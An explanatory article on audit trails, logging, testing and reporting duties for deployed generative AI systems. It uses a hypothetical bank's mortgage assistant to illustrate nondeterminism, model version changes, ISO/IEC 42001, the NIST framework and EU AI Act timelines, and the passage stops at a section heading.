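# Audit logging, testing and reporting duties for deployed generative AI systems

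## The systems, the people responsible and the kinds of record

A generative AI system is a product that uses a trained model to produce text, images, software code or actions, such as sending an email or querying a database. Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices now run such systems, and they increasingly have to record what the systems do, test them before and during use, and report on them to outsiders. These duties come from laws, contracts, technical standards and internal policies. They have much the same purpose, which is that when a system gives harmful advice or takes a wrong action, someone who had no part in building it should be able to find out what happened and who allowed it.

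*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that after an error, many organisations cannot work out which version of a system was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release. Either the records are spread across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads, or nobody made them.

### The model and the system around it

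The model is the part of the system that has learned from data. In a system that writes text, it is usually a large language model, which consists of billions of numbers (parameters) adjusted during training and an architecture, the calculations that apply those numbers to an input. The model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. Other components provide the window a customer types into and the connection to today's mortgage rates. The system is the model and the other components together.

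Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and standards documents, and found that definitions were often ambiguous or inconsistent about where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. They propose an easily applied rule that trained parameters and their architecture belong to the model, and everything else belongs only to the system. The system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation) is therefore outside the model, and so are the documents that the system looks up while answering. Filters, which block certain questions or answers, are a mixed case, since some are lists of rules and others are small trained models. Companies add to the confusion by selling a model, its filters and a system prompt as one package and calling it a "model".

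The distinction between a model and a system built on it matters because different people can be responsible for each. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the app's developers rather than the underlying model because components the developers had added drew out the obscene output. AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions using tools, are also systems in this sense, and the European Commission reads the EU's AI Act as covering them under its existing definitions.

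### A bank and its mortgage assistant

The example used throughout is a hypothetical retail bank, adapted from a scenario in Ojewale and colleagues. The bank offers customers a mortgage assistant on its website and in its app. The assistant explains products, estimates what a customer can afford and passes the customer on to the right member of staff. Loan officers still make the lending decisions. The bank rents the model from another company and reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Unlike the bank in the original scenario, this one does not train the model further.

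Some months after launch, a customer complains. The assistant had recommended a mortgage, but the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, later told the customer that it did not suit someone with their income. A loan officer passes the complaint to the risk and compliance team, which has to find out whether the assistant was working as intended. Control over the assistant is divided as follows.

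| Part | In the mortgage assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented large language model | Model's provider |
| Servers | Machines that run the model for many customers at once | Model's provider or a cloud company |
| System prompt | Instructions on tone, permitted topics and when to involve staff | Bank |
| Retrieved documents | Product catalogue, current rates, eligibility rules | Bank |
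| Tools | Affordability calculator, appointment booking | Bank |
| Filters | Checks on questions and answers | Bank, often alongside the provider's own |
| User interface | Chat window on the website and in the app | Bank |
| Message | The question, and whatever the customer reveals about income and savings | Customer |

A provider is an organisation that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. The company that rents out the model is the model's provider. The bank is the mortgage assistant's deployer and also its provider, because it put the assistant together and offers it under its own name. The legal duties of each role depend on the system and its use.

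Nobody in this arrangement sees the whole system. The provider's engineers know what changed in the model last month but not which committee at the bank approved the assistant. The bank's engineers can read their own system prompt but cannot inspect the model's parameters. The customer has only the answer on the screen and perhaps a screenshot.

### Why such a system is harder to account for than ordinary software

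The bank's website has had a mortgage calculator for years. The same income and deposit always give the same result unless the bank installs a new version or updates the rates. An investigator who has the version and the inputs can run the calculation again and get the same result, but usually can't reproduce the assistant's answers this way.

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual rule:

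$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. At high temperatures, unlikely tokens come up more often. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, so at temperature zero the same question should produce the same answer every time.

In practice, identical requests at temperature zero often produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes asking one large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can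 change the order in which the chips add up numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they go. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A very small difference in the model's scores can change which of two close candidates it picks for the next token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers with software that keeps the order of addition fixed whatever the batch, though it ran somewhat slower. Only whoever runs the servers can install this software. A customer can sometimes fix the seed of the random draw, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls the sampling and not the effect of the batch. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, notes that commercial APIs still do not guarantee identical outputs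 for identical inputs. The bank may also be unable to choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which covers the company's Claude models, shows that the API version of October 2026 rejects any request to set it.

Variation between runs is a particular problem for banks. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, argue that a financial institution must be able to reproduce an AI-driven decision for its regulators months or years later. In their small test, answers based on retrieved company filings varied more between runs than database queries did, and a mortgage assistant relies heavily on retrieved text. Banks probably can't expect exact reproduction from most rented models, but they can store each answer when the customer receives it, together with everything that went into producing it. Re-running the question later gives a sample of how the assistant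 tends to answer, which is useful for testing but can't replace the original answer.

The provider can also change or withdraw the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and switched the model off on November 30. If the bank had been using it and a customer complained in December about advice from September, the bank could no longer query the model that gave the advice. Cloud companies add their own arrangements. Microsoft's *model versions* page describes a platform where a customer can keep one version until it is retired or let the platform upgrade the deployment automatically. Microsoft announces a new default version at least two weeks ahead and warns that the model's behaviour may change. A bank that forgot it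 had chosen automatic upgrades might not notice that its chat service was using a different model.

Providers announce those changes, but others may come without notice. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) at 10 providers over more than four months, and found 37 points at which the outputs appeared to change permanently. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download their parameters. They detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All 37 are only suspected changes, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software and no provider confirmed one. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The cause hardly matters to a deployer, since the assistant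 behaves differently either way and the version name in the bank's files stays the same.

The system prompt, the retrieved documents and the customer's own words reach the model while the system is running. They all shape the answer, but none of them is program code. In 2025 the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A routine edit could also change the answers at the bank. If an employee rewrote a sentence in the eligibility rules at midday, the assistant could recommend one mortgage in the morning and a different one in the afternoon to people on the same income. The software's version history would not show the change, because no engineer had released anything.

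### Logs, audit trails and audits

A log is a store of time-stamped entries about events in a system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, defines a log in nearly the same way, with the log entry as its basic unit. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the text had reached the final-draft stage, so the wording could still change. The draft allows entries from outside the system as well as from its components. For instance, the bank's software can record each request it sends, and the model's provider can record each request it receives.

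An audit trail is a chronological record that links technical events with the human decisions that authorised them, and an organisation keeps it so that others can check it. A log entry might show that version 14 of the system prompt went live at 9:02 on a Tuesday. The audit trail would also show who approved version 14, for which customers and on what conditions, and would point to the test results that person had. A good audit trail provides traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was working at a given time. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but a person still has to judge whether the change on Tuesday caused the bad advice on Wednesday.

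An audit is an examination, and records are its raw material. ISO/IEC, borrowing from an older standard on auditing, describe it as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence" and for judging how far that evidence satisfies a set of criteria. Their notes sort audits by who conducts them:

- In a first-party audit an organisation examines itself, or hires someone to do so on its behalf. The bank's internal audit department checks whether the compliance team approved every change to the system prompt.
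- In a second-party audit the examiner has an interest in the organisation, as a customer does. The bank, which buys access to the model, inspects how the model's provider handles changes.
- In a third-party audit the examiner is an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a government agency. A financial supervisor examines the bank.

The bank can thus undergo one audit and conduct another in the same month. An audit it commissions as a check on itself is a first-party audit, even if an outside consultant does the work.

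### Human reviewers and outside reviewers

A human reviewer is a person inside the deploying organisation who checks a system's outputs or approves its actions. At the bank this might be a loan officer who reads the assistant's affordability estimate before relying on it, or an employee who reads a sample of conversations every week. Reviewers report wrong answers to a manager or the risk and compliance team, and that team decides whether to restrict the assistant and whether the matter must be reported to an authority. Reviewers can see a great deal, including the customer's file, but they work for the organisation whose product they are criticising.

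An outside reviewer is a regulator, independent auditor, customer or researcher who examines a system they did not build or run. A regulator sends its findings to the bank and may order changes. An independent auditor reports to whoever commissioned the audit, often the organisation being audited, while researchers usually publish. Outside reviewers have less reason to be lenient than insiders, but they usually have access to far less information. Chauvin's team had only the access of an ordinary API user, so it could detect a shift but not identify the cause.

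Internal auditors fall between the two groups. They work for the bank, but they examine how it controls the assistant, including whether the human reviewers did their work, and they report to senior management.

### From an event to an outside check

Suppose the assistant recommended the unsuitable mortgage on September 3. The bank's software records this event in a log entry with the question, the answer and the versions of the model and system prompt in use. Tests from before the launch and repeated tests since then give an idea of how often the assistant makes this kind of mistake. After the complaint, a loan officer reads the conversation, judges the recommendation wrong and writes down why. The compliance team reports the case to the bank's management and, where the law requires it, to an authority. The bank has meanwhile stated that its assistant refers every customer below a certain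 income to a member of staff, and a supervisor or independent auditor now checks that statement against the log, the test results and the loan officer's note. If the September 3 entry omits the system prompt version and nobody recorded it elsewhere, the auditor may never learn which instructions the assistant was using.

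## How operational governance differs from ethical principles

An ethical principle states a value without specifying what anyone has to do about it. Operational governance consists of the rules, jobs, tests and records through which an organisation acts on that value from day to day. In the mortgage case, the auditor can use the log to check the bank's statement that its assistant refers every customer below a certain income to a member of staff. If the bank had promised only to use AI responsibly, which is an ethical principle, the auditor would have nothing to compare with the log.

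### What published AI principles have in common

Companies, governments and professional bodies issued many AI principles in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and recorded which values came up in each. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Six other values appeared less often, and solidarity was the least common, with 6.

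The counts overstate the agreement because each heading covers several ideas. "Responsibility" includes accountability, legal liability and acting with integrity. A bank whose staff all act with integrity may still have no record of who approved a change. Under "transparency", some drafters wanted organisations to disclose source code, while others wanted disclosure of their data use, the system's limitations or the money they had invested in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while private companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

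### Mittelstadt's argument and the replies

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, starts from the close resemblance between AI principles and the four classic principles of medical ethics. Principles have had real influence in medicine, but Mittelstadt credits the institutions around them and argues that AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

- Common aims. Doctors and patients broadly want the same outcome, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe that kind of duty mainly to their shareholders.
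- A professional history. Medicine rewrote its standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Software engineering has no comparable body of norms, and its professional codes are short and theoretical.
- Proven methods of turning principles into practice. Hospitals can draw on ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents from earlier cases.
- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a developer expelled from a professional association can usually carry on working.

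The lack of proven methods matters most for the bank. People can sincerely disagree about what a word like "fair" requires. One manager may think that fair mortgage advice means applying the same eligibility rules to everyone. Another may think that the assistant should work equally well for customers with irregular incomes, which could require different questions or rules. Both can sign the same statement of principles. Mittelstadt's point is that their agreement does not justify either rule, so the bank has to argue for the rule separately.

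Hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to it. Other writers accept that principles are vague but see more use in them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) treats an organisation's declared principles as a "North Star" for internal auditors, who would examine a system before release for ways it could fall short of them. *From What to How* (2019) defends shared principles as a common framework for people who design AI together, but concedes that the gap between principles and practice is large. Neither paper argues that principles are enough by themselves, so neither contradicts Mittelstadt's conclusion.

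The premise about accountability has held up less well. Mittelstadt thought in 2019 that stronger legal mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, but the EU adopted its AI Act, which includes fines, in 2024. Banks also have a financial supervisor, which most software companies do not.

### Whether codes of ethics change what developers do

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics is enough to change developers' decisions. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw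 a short version of it. The other 34 students and 56 professionals learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive to keep working. Of the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code would have done so, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not.

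The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code chose one of the actions, compared with 59% of those without it. With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but the study could also miss a real effect just as large. It measured only what people said they would do. Because the comparison group had heard a general remark about ethics, the result concerns the added value of the code's text.

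One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. But the comparison was not randomized, so the students who mentioned the scandal may have differed from the others in other ways.

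In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals, using multimedia to present the ACM code. They again found no measurable effect on the answers, which makes it harder to attribute the lack of effect to how the code was presented. They suggest that future studies try more active forms of exposure.

In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 engineers, most of them on a university machine learning course, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample, and another received data without that flaw. Two more groups received the flawed data, one with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased and the other with the reminder and a jargon-free technical paper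 on how to correct for the flaw. Better data reduced bias most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and the group given the paper wrote worse programs than the group given only the reminder.

That was a course assignment for most participants and had nothing to do with generative AI. Still, it suggests that a bank would achieve more by changing the material people work with and checking that they followed the guidance than by circulating it. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies that similarly found a code affected unethical behaviour only where organisations built it into their culture and enforced it.

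Developers now also write ethical instructions for AI agents. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of 40,079 files that developers use to instruct coding agents. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents comply.

### The parts of a control

An operational control is a repeatable action or check that an organisation builds into its work to meet a particular requirement. A complete description of one has six parts:

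- the requirement, which states what has to be true
- the owner, the person or job responsible for it
- the trigger, the event or date that sets the control in motion
- the threshold, which separates a pass from a fail
- the evidence, the record that the control leaves behind
- the consequence of failure, which is what the organisation then does

The table lists controls that apply accountability and transparency to the mortgage assistant. The numbers are invented, and a real bank would have to justify its own.

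| Part | Accountability: changes to the assistant | Transparency: informing customers | Transparency: explaining an answer later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A manager approves every change to the system prompt, model version or eligibility rules before customers encounter it | Customers know that they are using an AI system and that a loan officer makes the decision | Staff can show which instructions and documents lay behind a recommendation |
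| Owner | Head of mortgage products | Head of customer communications | Lead engineer |
| Trigger | Any proposed change | Every new version of the chat window, and a survey twice a year | Every complaint, and 20 random conversations a month |
| Threshold | No live change without an approval | Notice appears in every test conversation; 90% of surveyed customers know who decides | Staff reconstruct every complaint case and at least 19 of the 20 others within two days |
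| Evidence | Approval with name, date, reasons and test results | Test results and survey answers | Reconstructed cases and a list of missing records |
| Consequence of failure | Engineers restore the last approved version and compliance staff investigate | The bank holds back the release or rewrites the notice | Engineers repair the logging; until then the assistant gives only general product information |

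Transparency requires two controls here because customers and investigators need different information. The accountability control also covers midday edits to the eligibility rules.

Many organisations have not put their ethical principles into practice. *Bridging the gap* (2025) reports interviews in which managers and executives said principles were less widely implemented than one might expect. It also reports a survey of AI developers, and concludes that managers need to translate the principles into rules for developers.

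### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Organisations can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, to help turn ethical principles into operational practice. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for AI. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry for a European edition, lists the main elements, including risk assessment, assessment of a system's impact, internal audits, management reviews and correction of any problems found. India adopted an identical national standard in July 2024, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024).

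Control A.6.2.8, in an annex to the standard, covers event logs. Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs* gives its wording, which requires an organisation to decide in which phases of a system's life to keep event logs, but "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". In terms of the six parts, this is a requirement with a minimum. The bank still has to name an owner and decide how often to check that logging works and what happens when it fails. Two certified companies could therefore have very different logs.

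The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a looser approach. It lists outcomes that organisations may aim for, grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One "govern" outcome is that the organisation plans ongoing monitoring, defines who is responsible and sets how often it will review its risk management. A NIST comparison table matches this outcome to clauses on risk and impact assessment in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so a bank could use much of the same work for both.

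In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations identify risks particular to that technology and proposes actions against them. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page describes the framework as voluntary and says that version 1.0 is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A bank that uses the framework to decide which risks to consider may therefore find the list changing for political reasons. The *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), published by the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts and reviewed in October, still uses version 1.0 and notes that no financial regulator has adopted it as a rule.

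### Turning legal articles into automatic checks

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) try to translate governance requirements into software. They turned the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, and some related duties, into 43 checks that each return pass or fail. Some run before a release, some determine whether the release may go ahead, and others run while people use the system. Each check leaves a record citing the relevant article of the Act.

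The difficulty is that the Act's language is often as open as an ethical principle. Article 15, for instance, demands "appropriate levels" of robustness, which includes resistance to attempts to trick the system, and gives no number. Paul and Nandy have the organisation declare one by a formula:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the pass rate that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop it declares tolerable, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose a provider claimed that its system resists 95% of attacks, with a tolerable drop of 3 points and a floor of 90%. The threshold is then 92%, and a system that resists 91% fails. If the provider had claimed only 85%, the floor would apply and the same system would pass.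 Because a cautious claim makes the test easier, it matters who sets the floor. The software stores all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can at least dispute them.

The automated checks found the same problems that experts had confirmed by hand in two company systems. The first was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day and had eight problems. One was that staff rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing it, and over six weeks the rate of made-up statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Another was that staff reviewed only 50 answers a day. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The automated audit took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged. The second system, which generated marketing texts, had four problems.

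The trial covered only two systems, and agreement with one team of experts can't reveal problems that both methods missed. People still have to judge whether a system is high-risk, run the organisation's quality management, take the system through the formal conformity procedure and interpret contracts with suppliers. Paul and Nandy name misplaced confidence as the main risk, since a pass covers only the criteria written into the software.

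### Passing the check and missing the aim

Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions inspections but polluted above the legal limits on the road. McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate that the excess pollution caused 59 early deaths in the US alone. The inspection had an exact threshold and produced evidence, but it measured emissions under conditions that the cars' software could detect, so passing it did not ensure cleaner air.

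A control can score well and still fail at its purpose, even when nobody cheats. The marketing system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful texts, which would look excellent in a report to management. But when the researchers tried 150 prompts designed to draw out claims that were technically true but deceptive, the filter let 34% of the misleading claims through. At the bank, a manager could approve every change to the mortgage assistant within seconds, without opening the test results, and the accountability control would still score perfectly.

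Mittelstadt warns that people who want ethics in a computable form will simplify hard questions until they fit. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes of conduct cannot guide engineers in uncertain situations and recommends deliberation instead. Both points are reasons to keep checking whether a control still serves the principle behind it.

The fairness check in *Governance-as-Code* shows why the bank has to decide which differences in treatment between customers are unfair before it can specify what the software should count as a failure. The software sends the same request many times, changing one detail about the customer, such as gender, nationality or income bracket. It then compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious they are and how strongly they recommend something. Any statistically significant difference is a failure. That rule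 seems sensible for gender or nationality, but a mortgage assistant ought to be more cautious with a customer on a low income. The complaint against the bank's assistant was that it recommended a loan unsuited to the customer's income. As it stands, the check could fail the assistant for giving suitable advice.

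## Which systems and organisations the law covers

The bank chose the controls in the previous section voluntarily. Which of these the law would have required depends more on the assistant's purpose than on its technology. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of the Act's most important dates in July 2026, and many summaries are out of date. One answer in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives August 2, 2026 as the cut-off for older high-risk systems, but that date no longer applies.

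### Who comes under the AI Act

The Act applies to providers that supply AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It therefore covers an American company that rents a model to a European bank, and a call centre in India that uses a chatbot to answer the bank's European customers. The Act exempts private use, military systems and systems built solely for scientific research. It also exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules, which cover most chatbots.

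The Commission sorts systems into four classes under the Act, which prohibits a few practices, sets extensive duties for high-risk systems, requires transparency from certain others and places no requirements on the rest. The Commission made its often-repeated estimate that 85% of systems carry no requirements while preparing the original proposal, before chatbots were widely used. The estimate does not fit generative AI well, because systems that interact with people or produce text or images usually have at least transparency duties.

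### High-risk systems and the duty to log

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A chat assistant that only explains a gas boiler's settings does not count unless its failure would endanger someone.

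Article 12 contains the logging duty. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for which the logs must be useful. In a system that scores loan applicants, they would work as follows:

- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. The log might show that rejections doubled after a model upgrade.
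- Helping the provider monitor the system after release. The provider could compare error rates across the lenders that use it.
- Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation. The lender could see that the system had started to score applications with missing documents.

Article 12 gives a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes in Article 12. Article 12 covers what the system can record, and other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a minimum period.

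These rules were due to start in August 2026 but now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Once the rules start, a provider that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model will need a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information, technical access and help it will receive. A bank that plans to offer such a system would do well to negotiate those terms now, since the supplier has little reason to reopen a contract later.

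The high-risk rules apply to a system put into service before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. It is unclear how much the exemption helps a private lender whose credit-scoring system uses a rented generative model, because the provider will eventually retire the model, and replacing it could well count as a significant change.

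### Whether monitoring and incident reporting started earlier

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and Article 73 requires those providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Published guides differ on when these duties begin. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, for incident reporting. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, has incident reporting start later, when the high-risk rules apply.

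The Latvian reading is probably right in practice, although the earlier date is correct on the wording alone. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX and keep the Act's general starting date. But both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed part. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, so it includes Articles 72 and 73. A credit-scoring system in service today therefore appears to be subject to neither article, at least until its provider redesigns it after December 2027.

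Other parts of the amendment fit this reading. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which would be very late for a duty that began in 2026. Machinery, which the amendment moved to a separate law, will get its own versions of both articles by August 2, 2028, with the stated aim of aligning them with the high-risk rules. Still, no provision explicitly delays the two duties, so a cautious provider would have a reporting procedure ready before December 2027.

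### Where the mortgage assistant falls

Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect fraud. A system's intended use is the one its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system that reads an applicant's payslips and gives the underwriters a score is clearly high-risk. An assistant that explains the difference between fixed and variable rates and books appointments is probably not, because it isn't meant to evaluate anyone.

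The bank's assistant explains mortgages, but it also estimates what a customer can afford, which brings it closer to being high-risk under the Act. If the estimate comes from an ordinary calculator and only guides the customer, the bank can fairly call it information. That argument is weaker if loan officers rely on the estimate when they decide. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and using personal data to evaluate someone's finances looks a lot like profiling.

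A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that consultation on them ran until late July. Until final guidelines exist, a bank in this position must make its own judgement and be able to defend it.

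The classification can also change when the software doesn't. If a branch manager tells loan officers to turn away anyone whose estimate is below the asking price, the bank is using the assistant to screen borrowers. The audit trail should include the reasons for the original classification and a rule that staff must ask before using the assistant for a new purpose.

Most chatbots, writing tools and coding assistants are nowhere near this line. Article 12 will not apply to them even after December 2027.

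### The transparency duties in Article 50

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. As the European Commission's *Article 50* page sets out, it contains four main duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
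- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Providers of systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty, and that transition period has ended.

As the assistant's provider, the bank must tell customers at the start of the first conversation that they are talking to an AI system. It also appears to be required to mark the assistant's answers in a machine-readable way, although the model's provider may be better placed to build in the marking. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists exceptions for source code, very short sequences of characters and output that only machines process, and mentions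 a narrow exception for some business uses. None of these obviously covers a customer chat.

If a bank's marketing staff publish an AI-written article on interest rates, they may have to label it. They don't need to if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission says a spelling check does not count as such a review.

Article 50 does not require a log, but organisations have a reason to keep evidence because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Organisations that sign the Commission's voluntary code on marking and labelling can rely on it to show compliance with those duties. Others must show compliance in another adequate way and may face more requests for information. The code does not cover the notice that a customer is talking to AI, so the bank would want dated test results showing that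 the notice appeared. For the interest-rate article, it would want a note of who reviewed it and what they changed.

Two older duties also apply outside the high-risk class. Article 4 requires the bank to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the amended text does not require any particular level of knowledge. Since December 2, 2026, the prohibitions in Article 5 have included systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent. A provider can break this rule unintentionally if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Makers of image generators therefore have a strong reason to test their safeguards and record how they responded to misuse, even though no logging article covers them.

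### General-purpose models and their enforcement

The company that rents the model to the bank has its own duties. Most large language models are general-purpose, meaning that they can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build them into many different systems. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the content they used for training. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft (Foo, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Reuters, 2025). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

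For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a provider that ignored these duties. Formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which alone supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it can enter premises, copy records, demand access to the system and order a company to retain data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

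The mortgage assistant is not in that group, because the bank and the model's provider are separate companies. National authorities supervise it, and if the bank offered a high-risk credit system, the authority would normally be the bank's financial supervisor. A duty can be in force in a country where nobody is yet checking compliance. In its summer 2026 review, the Future of Privacy Forum counted only five member states that had notified a contact point to the Commission, and three more whose notifications were still provisional.

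### Records that financial law already requires

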